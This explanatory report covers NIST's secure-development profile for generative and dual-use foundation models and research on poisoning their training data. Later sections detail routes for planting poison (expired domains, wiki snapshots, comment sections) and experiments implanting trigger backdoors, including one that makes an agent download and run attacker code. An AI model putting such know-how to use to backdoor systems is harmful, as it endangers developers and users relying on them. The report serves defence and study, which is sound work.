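# Security practices for AI training data and dual-use foundation models under voluntary standards

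## What are these practices, and who are they for?

An AI model like those behind chatbots and image generators is built from training data, which can be text, pictures or other material. A training program uses this data to calculate billions of numbers, called model weights, which determine how the finished model responds to its input. An attacker who slips manipulated material into the training data can change what the model learns, and one who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it. Security practices for AI development are the measures an organisation takes against this kind of tampering and theft, in addition to the usual protection of its code and computers.

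In July 2024, the US government published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), which sets out 48 numbered tasks. Each task has a suggested priority, and most have advice specific to AI. The document's catalogue number is SP 800-218A, and this report calls it the Profile, after its subtitle, "An SSDF Community Profile".

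The publisher, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement, testing and technical standards. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes it responsible for guidelines on the security of federal information systems. Private companies often adopt those guidelines too, but NIST does not inspect or fine companies.

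### The framework underneath

The Profile supplements an older and more general list, the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), and Booth and colleagues warn against using the Profile alone. NIST published the first version of the SSDF in April 2020 and version 1.1 in February 2022. In between, it held a workshop and received more than 150 position papers, according to the draft of the next version, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025).

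Most software development models include little detail on security, and the SSDF fills that gap. According to NIST's project web page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, NIST took the practices from existing guides by industry and volunteer bodies, including the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP). Each practice specifies an outcome but leaves the method open. For instance, a company should ensure that its developers receive security training suited to their role, but it can choose the course and teacher.

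The practices fall into four groups. Prepare the Organization (PO) covers people, processes and tools. Protect the Software (PS) covers keeping intruders away from the code and letting customers check that a release is genuine. Produce Well-Secured Software (PW), the largest group, covers design, coding and testing. Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) covers finding and fixing the flaws expected to reach releases despite the other practices, and tracing their causes. Each task is numbered by group, practice and task, so PW.7.2 is the second task under the seventh PW practice.

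### From executive order to final text

The AI version began on 30 October 2023, when President Biden told NIST in Executive Order 14110 to write a "companion resource" to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. NIST held a virtual workshop on 17 January 2024 (NIST, 2025, earlier copy of the project page). It published a draft for comment in April and released the final text on 26 July, 270 days after the order.

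Much of the AI expertise in the document came from the workshop, where speakers and attendees suggested how to adapt existing tasks to models. The document also draws on NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning and its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a broader guide to managing AI risks.

NIST uses "Community Profile" to mean the SSDF with additions for one kind of software. Anyone may write one, and NIST offers to list those that outsiders publish, but as of April 2026 it knew of none.

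### Which models

Two kinds of model fall under the Profile. Generative AI covers models that imitate the structure of their input data in order to produce new text, images, audio or video. The term "dual-use foundation model" is narrower, and its definition, which Booth and colleagues took over from the executive order, has several conditions. The model must have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of the data and needs no human labels. It must contain at least tens of billions of parameters and be applicable in a wide range of contexts. And it must perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The definition includes three examples of such tasks:

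- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks on a wide range of targets by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A dual-use foundation model still counts as one when it has safeguards. For example, a model that could help design a nerve agent counts even if it refuses every request to do so. This makes sense for security purposes, since someone who steals the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

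Every task in the Profile applies to both generative models and dual-use foundation models, so the distinction between them matters less than the title suggests. A text generator with five billion parameters, for example, is too small to meet the dual-use definition but is still in scope because it is generative.

### Which organisations

Booth and colleagues wrote for three audiences. Model producers develop their own generative or dual-use models. System producers build software on top of a model, whether or not they made the model. Acquirers obtain a product or service that uses AI. If a hospital buys a note-taking assistant from a software firm, and the assistant runs on a model from a large AI laboratory, then the laboratory is the model producer, the firm is the system producer and the hospital is the acquirer.

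The three can use the same list in different ways. The laboratory can work through it to reduce the number of vulnerabilities in its model and limit the damage from those it misses. The firm can use the list's vocabulary to question the laboratory, and again when it builds the model into its own product. The hospital can explain its security requirements to the laboratory and the firm in terms they already know.

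Responsibility in such a chain is shared, and the Profile does not specify who should do what. Booth and colleagues suggest that the acquirer agree with the producers on who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest to its compliance. A large buyer may be able to insist on such an agreement, but a small one faced with a laboratory's standard terms probably cannot.

### Why a model is harder to secure than a program

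Ordinary software security depends on a fairly clean separation between code, which gives instructions, and data, which the code processes. Developers review the code and treat the data with suspicion. This separation is less clear in AI models, because training data shapes a model's behaviour much as code shapes a program's. Yet nobody wrote the data for that purpose, and some of it may come from unknown or untrusted sources. Users also talk to the model in plain language, so an attacker's instructions arrive through the same channel as innocent questions. Booth and colleagues describe the model, its weights and the data around it as forming closed loops that an attacker can manipulate.

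Large models are also harder to inspect than ordinary software. A reviewer can read a program's source code line by line, but a model's weights are a file of numbers, and reading them doesn't directly show what the model will do. According to the Profile, some models are complex enough that malicious code inside them could run undetected.

A model's weights don't exist until training and fine-tuning are over, whereas the source code that defines its architecture exists before training and can be tracked with familiar version control methods. To account for the weights fully, a developer would need a record of every step in collecting the data, processing it and running the training. Booth and colleagues concede that such tracking has limits, and they call model development "still much more of an art than an exact science".

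They propose a compromise. The organisation should follow secure practices for any part of the model that those practices can fully cover. For the rest, it should go as far as it can and record which parts remain uncovered. This last step is easy to overlook, but it may be the most useful to an outsider, because a list of known gaps gives more information about a model's security than a general assurance does.

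### How to read the table

The body of the Profile is one long table. One row, for example, covers task PO.1.2, under which the organisation should identify and document all the security requirements its software has to meet, and keep them up to date. This wording comes unchanged from the SSDF. The next column gives the task's priority, here "high", and after that come the additions for AI, each with a letter and a number.

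- R1 is a recommendation, something the organisation should do. Its policies should support all current security requirements for AI model development, including those in model operations and data science, whether they come from laws, regulations, contracts or standards.
- C1 is a consideration, something it should think about doing. It might reuse or expand its existing data classification policy, the rules that sort data by how sensitive they are.
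- N1 is a note, for information only. Documentation for a model may take the form of data, model or system cards, which are short structured descriptions of a dataset, a model or a product.

The first item's full label is PO.1.2.R1. A final column lists matching passages in other documents, which for this item are seven entries of the AI RMF.

The Profile lacks the SSDF's examples of how to carry out the task, so readers have to consult the SSDF for them. For PO.1.2, the draft of SSDF version 1.2 by Booth and colleagues suggests reviewing all requirements at least once a year, and sooner after a major vulnerability or security incident. NIST was considering adding a column of AI-specific examples to a later edition of the Profile.

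The priorities are also an addition, since the SSDF does not rank its tasks. "High" means critically important for the security of model development compared with other tasks, "medium" means that a task supports it directly, and "low" means that a task is beneficial but generally no more important than most others. A count of the rows gives this distribution:

| Group | Tasks | High | Medium | Low | Absent from SSDF 1.1 |
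|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization (PO) | 14 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Protect Software (PS) | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) | 19 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 21 | 22 | 5 | 6 |

The ranking puts 43 of 48 tasks at high or medium, so it gives a small team limited help in deciding what to leave out. The last column is more informative. Of the six tasks that NIST added, one covers continuous monitoring of development environments (PO.5.3). The other five cover training data or weights: protecting the data (PS.1.2), protecting the weights (PS.1.3), and checking, tracing and supplementing the data before use (PW.3.1 to PW.3.3). Ten of the inherited tasks have no AI-specific advice.

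In the first version of the SSDF, PW.3.1 was the task of telling suppliers about security requirements. NIST moved that task to PO.1.3 in 2021 and retired the old number, but the Profile then reused PW.3 for the integrity of training data. Someone who finds "PW.3.1" in a contract or spreadsheet should check which document it refers to.

### Preparing the organisation

The first four practices, PO.1 to PO.4, contain eleven tasks, most of which extend ordinary management duties to the people who build models. Under PO.1, the organisation includes AI development in its security requirements, passes those requirements on to suppliers, and chooses model architectures and training techniques with cybersecurity, privacy and reproducibility in mind. Under PO.2, it gives security responsibilities to model developers, operations staff and data scientists, trains them in threats to AI models, and obtains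 a commitment from its leadership.

PO.3 covers toolchains, the linked programs used to take software from first draft to release. Booth and colleagues would like the vast majority of the work of securing model development to be automated, given the scale at which models are built, and they recommend checking the tools themselves as often as the risk warrants. PO.4 covers criteria for judging whether software has passed its security checks, with guardrails throughout the AI life cycle and perhaps human approval when a result exceeds a risk threshold.

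Much of this is loose enough that an organisation could satisfy it with paperwork alone. A memo from the chief executive would arguably meet the recommendation that leadership commit to secure practices. Task PO.3.3 is more substantive, although its priority is only medium. The task is to configure tools to produce artifacts, which are evidence that a practice took place. One example is an attestation, or signed statement, of a training dataset's integrity and provenance (the record of where the data came from). Without such evidence, a customer has to trust the producer's claim that it followed the practice.

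### What the Profile leaves out

The Profile covers model development: finding data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model, and integrating it into other software. Deployment and operation are out of scope, as is most data governance other than the cybersecurity of the data that goes into a model. This boundary is not entirely strict. For example, Task RV.1.1 includes a recommendation to log and analyse all of a model's inputs and outputs, and much of that can happen only once the model is in use.

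The Profile is also limited to cybersecurity. Booth and colleagues refer readers to other NIST publications for privacy, intellectual property and bias as risks in their own right. They treat human-written and AI-generated code alike, reasoning that developers should evaluate all source code before using it.

Within that scope, each organisation can adapt or omit items after weighing risk, cost, feasibility and applicability. Booth and colleagues call the Profile a starting point for this risk-based approach, "not a checklist to follow". The flexibility is sensible, since a start-up that fine-tunes a small image model and a laboratory that trains a frontier model face different attackers. But it also means that two companies can both claim to follow the Profile while doing very different things.

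### What "voluntary" means

A voluntary standard is a published standard or guideline that nobody has to follow unless a law, contract or policy adopts it. The Profile fits this definition because its opening pages allow nongovernmental organisations to use it "on a voluntary basis", and it contains no deadline, audit procedure or penalty. A recommendation that uses the word "should" is therefore NIST's advice and creates no duty.

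A contract can make a voluntary practice mandatory. If the hospital in the earlier example writes PS.1.2 into its contract, the supplier who signs must protect the training data. Governments can do the same through purchasing rules, as US agencies did when they asked software suppliers for attestations based on the SSDF.

### Where the text stands now

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. In a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he called his predecessor's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The Profile remained in place after the revocation. NIST had issued it under statutory authority from 2014, which did not depend on Executive Order 14110, and lists the text of 26 July 2024 as final. In January 2025 the project page still had a sentence connecting the Profile to Executive Order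 14110, but NIST had removed it by April 2026. The Profile itself still cites the revoked order and uses its definitions.

NIST documents from autumn 2026 may use "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* page attributes the change to Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which directs the agency to adopt the new term.

NIST is also revising the SSDF. Executive Order 14306, published in June 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), required a preliminary update by 1 December 2025 and a final one within 120 days of the preliminary update's publication. The draft of version 1.2 came out on 17 December, which put the final deadline in mid-April 2026. NIST gave a target of 31 March in a slide presentation but missed it, as its project page still listed 1.1 as the final version on 13 April. It appears not to have finished the revision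 since. The document history on the landing page for the Booth and colleagues draft lists only the draft itself.

The revision's stated aims don't include AI, and the draft's introduction, reference list and change log mention neither AI nor the Profile. The draft's main additions are two practices for software in general, PO.6 on continuous improvement and PS.4 on robust and reliable updates. The Profile is an overlay on version 1.1 and has no entries for either practice, so a model producer who moved to version 1.2 would have to work out alone what a reliable update means for model weights.

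## How easily can training data be tampered with?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a model learns something the attacker wants. It is the main attack that the Profile's training data tasks guard against.

The attack exploits the way language models ordinarily learn. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token slightly more likely next time, regardless of who wrote the text. If the same strange text follows a rare phrase in enough documents, the model learns to connect the two, just as it learns that "Eiffel" often comes before "Tower". An attacker can plant such documents in material the developer will download, without needing access to the developer's computers.

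### Backdoors and general damage

Some poisoned data makes a model worse at everything, which a developer will probably notice in routine tests. Other poisoned data creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in its input. Routine tests don't contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models with four billion parameters. These models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

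General damage depends on the share of the data that is bad. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether some of the training tokens were corrupt. They then measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text, on clean material. The results roughly fitted the formula

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, and C and a are fitted constants.

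Halder and colleagues found values of the exponent a that were not whole numbers and that drifted with training time and model size. They proved that a would be 2 if the error changed smoothly with the poisoned share ε. A well-trained model is at a minimum of error, so a little poison shifts it by a distance proportional to ε, and the error rises with the square of that distance. Their explanation for the fitted exponents, which they can prove only for a much simpler model, relies on data in which rare examples carry much of the information.

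Whatever the exponent, an attacker who wants to ruin a model's overall performance has to corrupt more text as the dataset grows. The experiments below suggest that backdoors follow a different rule.

### How NIST sorts the attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest final edition of NIST's attack catalogue, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and the access and knowledge the attacker needs. Poisoning happens during training, while other attacks, such as feeding misleading inputs to a finished model, come after deployment.

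The catalogue distinguishes three goals for someone who poisons data:

| Kind of poisoning | Attacker's goal | Inputs affected | Difficulty of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Make the model useless | All or most | Standard performance measures usually reveal it |
| Targeted | Change the answer in a few chosen cases | Those cases only | Very hard to defend against |
| Backdoor | Make the model misbehave on demand | Those containing the trigger | Cleaning the data works less well when the poison is a small share |

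Some attackers can only add or change training examples, while others can also set the labels that tell a model the right answer, or change the training code or the model's weights. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its data and architecture. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker knows little or nothing, and "gray-box" attacks lie in between. Someone who posts text on a public website and hopes that a developer will collect it is close to a black-box attacker and controls only a tiny part of the data.

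Backdoors usually require the attacker to act twice, first to plant the behaviour and later to put the trigger in the finished model's input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training data and later inputs. The second step is a real obstacle, though Hu and colleagues avoided it by using a trigger that occurs naturally.

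The first known data poisoning attack, from 2006, misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2008, researchers sent a spam filter spam full of words from legitimate emails, which made it start blocking real mail. The first backdoor planted through poisoned data dates from 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The resulting classifier put any image with the patch into the category they had chosen.

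On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the catalogue, SP 2400-102, for comment until 18 December. The draft uses the term "super intelligence" and still sorts attacks by stage, goal, capability and knowledge. It focuses on agents, which are models that can take actions such as running commands or sending messages, and adds an index of attacks on them. This matters for poisoning because a backdoor in an agent can cause a bad action, not just the bad text it would produce in a chatbot.

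### How poison gets into a dataset

Most early research assumed that the attacker could change some of the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether this was realistic and found two weaknesses in how people compiled and shared large datasets.

The first weakness affects datasets made of links. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of image web addresses with a caption for each. Its maintainers did not distribute the images, for reasons such as storage costs and copyright, so everyone who uses the list has to download them, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired and someone else can buy them. The new owner controls what the old links return, and the dataset's users can't tell whether an image has changed unless they can compare the file with the original.

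Carlini and colleagues checked ten image datasets in 2022. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought enough expired domains to control between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60, the attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors by tampering with similar shares of the training data, although in some of them the attacker could also change the captions, which buying a domain does not allow. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired.

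The second weakness affects sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers often train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever a page contained when they were taken. The snapshot schedule was predictable to the minute, so a false edit needed to last only briefly. Carlini and colleagues warned Wikipedia and the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six now have integrity checks, which detect whether a downloaded file differs from the one originally indexed.

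Those checks don't help with text that was already bad when the developer collected it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, where outsiders can add text to a great many websites. They wanted to know how often a planted comment would reach a training dataset. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their text into saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in many training datasets. They then ran the pages through the openly published filters of one such dataset, Dolma 3. The chance of success is a product of three numbers:

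- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section;
- 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page;
- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for language, quality and other properties.

Multiplying these together gives about 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the dataset, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages chosen at random. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 attempts if every comment section accepted the post. Some sites require a login or block automated posts, so the true figure is higher.

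Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of documents is a larger share than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). This comparison somewhat overstates the danger, since an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach that share. Their estimate also comes from a single set of filters, and large AI companies may use stricter ones. Still, the filters judged whole pages and were not designed to find hostile passages within them. Advertisements, the other route the group examined, did not work because their text doesn't appear in the archived pages.

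### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack by the percentage of the training data that was poisoned, often 0.1%. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark study, found this percentage a poor basis for comparing attacks, though its experiments did not include today's large language models.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes a larger test by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, except that some of the smaller ones received half or double that amount. The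 researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish.

An attack that added 100 poisoned documents to the training data failed. With 250, it worked on models of every size tested. The models wrote normally until a trigger appeared, then produced nonsense. The largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this made little difference.

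The 250 documents contained about 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. The largest model learned from 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens of training text, the same documents made up 0.0035%.

An attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned documents is more worrying than one that needs a fixed share of the data, because training sets keep growing. If an attack needed 0.1% of the data, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. A model trained on ten times more data would need ten times as many, so the size of the largest datasets would offer some protection. If 250 documents are enough regardless of size, this protection disappears. A bigger dataset may even be easier to poison, since its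 developer collects text from more places and has more of it to check.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the dilution by learning from fewer examples. They found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they continued training a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

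The threshold of 250 may not hold for other attacks or models. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. An attacker would gain little from it beyond annoying users. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was also small by the standards of 2026, and nobody has published the same experiment on a frontier model. The main experiment ended before the stage where developers turn a raw model into a useful assistant, and that stage might remove a backdoor.

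### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Developers usually train a model in several stages. They pretrain it on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and often then train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. The datasets for the later stages are much smaller and mostly private, which makes them harder for outsiders to reach. However, developers often obtain them from contractors and other third parties, who could tamper with them.

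Continued training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching models on clean text, the attack gradually became less reliable. The rate of decline varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed in, but they had too few runs to explain why.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on the later stages of training. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the attacker's trigger. Further training on clean preference data reduced that rate to nearly zero.

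The backdoor was still present, however. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. With another common method, which first trains a separate model to score answers, poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect by itself but worked when combined with poisoned fine-tuning data. A developer who tested each dataset's effect separately could therefore conclude that both were harmless. In these combined attacks, the same attacker tampered with both datasets and used the same trigger in each, which would be difficult unless one supplier provided both.

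The evidence on poison planted in pretraining conflicts. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, to create a general bias that needed no trigger. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, it fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. These results suggest that later training removes this kind of bias more effectively from larger models.

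Hu and colleagues found the opposite. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1%, or about half a million documents, was poison. The poison was meant to create a backdoor that would make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and a final stage of practice on command-line tasks.

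One of their triggers was a company's name in a file path, which could appear on that company's machines without any help from the attacker. The share of test prompts on which the attack succeeded rose with model size:

| Parameters | Company name in file path | Rare string planted by attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

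These figures are higher than the attacker's chance of success on any single attempt. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. They argue, reasonably, that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

Poisoned documents that described the trigger and the command in ordinary prose worked far better than those that imitated a conversation with an agent, which reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger in the largest model. This makes poison harder to filter out by format, because ordinary prose has no conspicuous format.

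The two studies may disagree because they planted different things. Fine-tuning on everyday conversations could plausibly correct a general bias but not a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. This would also fit the results of Sanderson and colleagues, whose clean preference data dealt with harmful requests, the same area as their backdoor. However, none of the three groups tested this explanation, and the largest model in the Graf study was smaller than the middle one in the Hu study.

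Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison with the rare-string trigger. When they poisoned 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. They ran this test only once, and a run with 20 times as much poison produced a rate of only 0.8%, so the exact rates are unreliable. But 2,500 documents is ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, and the effect was far weaker. With published methods, planting a useful backdoor that survives later training probably takes many more than 250 documents.

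### What has happened outside research?

All the attacks on language models described above took place in experiments, and there is much less evidence of deliberate tampering outside them. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. In a later public comment on the risks of AI agents, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, asserted that Russia, China and Iran had already adopted some attack techniques against ordinary language models (FDD, 2026). However, the passage groups data poisoning and backdoors with indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a finished model reads. It therefore doesn't establish that any of the three countries has altered training data.

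The individual steps of such an attack are common. Criminals have long bought expired domains to spread malware or steal data, and automated accounts flood comment sections with spam. The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for most crimes, because a successful backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger. Even then, the developer might mistake the result for an ordinary model error.

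A breach at a company that supplies training data doesn't necessarily involve poisoning. An intruder who only copies a dataset can expose trade secrets or the personal details of the people who wrote the examples, but the supplier's own copy is unchanged and a model trained on it is no less trustworthy. To poison the data, the intruder must be able to change the files, and a developer must then train on the changed version. After a breach, customers should therefore ask whether the intruder could write to the dataset as well as read it, and whether the supplier has an earlier copy to compare it with.

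Stealing training data can make it easier to poison later. Someone who has read a company's fine-tuning data knows the format and topics of its examples, and can write poisoned ones that blend in. In NIST's terms, the theft turns a black-box attacker into a gray-box one, who has partial knowledge of the system.

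## What should a developer do with training data before using it?

The Profile's advice on preparing data appears in three of its four groups of tasks. A developer would follow it in roughly this order:

| Step | Task | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Record where the data came from and which data has no known origin | PW.3.2 | Medium |
| Verify the data's integrity and look for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering | PW.3.1 | High |
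| Protect the data from unauthorised access and changes | PS.1.2, PO.5.1 | High |
| Keep evidence of the checks | PO.3.3 | Medium |
| Consider disclosing where the data came from | PS.3.2 | Medium |
| Add adversarial samples, under controls | PW.3.3 | Medium |

These steps apply to testing, fine-tuning and alignment data as well as pretraining text. Test data needs them even though a model doesn't learn from it, because an attacker who can change the test data can hide a fault that the test would have revealed.

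The task priorities don't quite match the order in which the work needs to be done. PW.3.1, a high-priority task, includes a recommendation to verify the data's provenance where it is known, but the records needed for this come from PW.3.2, a medium-priority task. A team that did all the high-priority tasks first would reach the provenance check before it had those records.

### Recording where data came from

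A provenance record for a licensed news archive might include the supplier, the delivery date and every later processing step. The record for a web page might be little more than an address and a download time. Some data has no reliable record, and Booth and colleagues ask developers to document which data that is. After an incident, investigators can use that list to decide where to look first. A cautious developer could also use it earlier, for example to keep data of unknown origin out of fine-tuning, where datasets are small and each example has more influence.

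The record should also cover the software that collects and cleans the data. If a new version of a text extraction program starts keeping comment sections, the dataset becomes more exposed to planted comments without any tampering. The Profile recommends version tracking for such tools under PS.3.1, a low-priority task.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published more detailed advice, *AI Data Security* (2025), with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. This advice is also voluntary, and is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encouraged federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

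The agencies want developers to use data from authoritative sources where possible and to keep its history in an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but not change old ones. Whoever changes a dataset should add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. Even cropping an image should create a new entry that notes the change. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

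The agencies also advise buyers to consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify formally that what they supply is free from known compromised data. A supplier who has never looked for poisoned data can honestly sign such a certificate, because it covers only known problems. Buyers would learn much more from test results and a description of the supplier's filtering methods, which the agencies elsewhere suggest suppliers should ideally provide.

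### How a hash manifest works

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different code. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the word "hello" produces a code that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" produces one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code as the first.

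A hash manifest is a list of files with their codes. The developer uses it as follows:

1. When the data arrives, compute the hash of every file and write it in the manifest.
2. Sign the manifest and store it separately from the data. Otherwise, an intruder who changed a file could simply update its entry.
3. Before each training run, compute the hashes again and compare them with the manifest. Look for missing and unlisted files too.
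4. Discard or investigate anything that doesn't match.

This is cheap. A SHA-256 code takes up 32 bytes, so the codes for a billion documents fit into 32 gigabytes.

A manifest detects any change made after the first step, whether the cause is an intruder, a dishonest employee or a faulty disk. It also stops the expired-domain attack on datasets made of links, if the curator publishes a hash with each link. But harmless changes also fail the check. If a website compresses its old pictures to save space, those pictures will drop out of the dataset, so a list of links loses more of its content as it ages.

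Data that was already poisoned when the developer collected it will pass every later check. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that some opponents of AI run services that feed false content to the crawlers that collect web pages for training. One of these, Poison Fountain, generates text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can pass on to crawlers. Others are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time.

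Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sources. Zhang and colleagues checked archived pages against the hashes Common Crawl had recorded for them. A match shows that a page is exactly what the crawler received, which in this case was poison or nonsense. Only 14 of the documents came from Poison Fountain, and the researchers did not train a model on any of them, so their effect is unknown. But they are evidence that people outside research are trying to poison training data and that some of their output reaches a major source of it.

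Blocking known poisoned documents by their hashes wouldn't work against Poison Fountain, which generates a new document for every request. All 14 of its archived documents were different.

### Datasets from the web

How useful a hash is depends on how the dataset was compiled. For curated lists of links, the NSA and its partners recommend publishing hashes and periodically downloading the linked material again to check for changes.

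The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by timing edits just before a snapshot. For sites that anyone can edit, they suggest taking snapshots of pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for volunteers to review them before release. Both measures depend on reviewers to recognise bad edits, and reviewers may miss subtle ones.

A general web crawl is the hardest case because there is no trusted original to compute a hash from. The agencies propose relying on agreement between sources instead. A developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them. This would also exclude most rare material, and it offers less protection against someone who posts the same claim in thousands of comment sections. The agencies advise organisations that lack the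 resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled data at all until there is some infrastructure for establishing trust. That would rule out the main source of text for pretraining large language models.

### How much can a filter achieve?

PW.3.1 also asks developers to analyse what the data contains. Booth and colleagues list methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and suggest that a person might examine the data too. They do not say how accurate a method should be.

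An illustrative example shows why accuracy matters so much. Suppose that a developer has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. This is the number that was enough to plant a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It therefore flags

0.99 × 250 ≈ 247.5 poisoned documents

0.001 × 999,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000 clean documents

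and the share of its flags that are right is

247.5 / (247.5 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.00025

or about one in 4,000. If the filter catches only half of the poison and its error rate on clean documents stays the same, the results change as follows:

| Poison caught | Poisoned documents left | Clean documents discarded | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 or 3 | About 1 million | 1 in 4,000 |
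| 50% | 125 | About 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |

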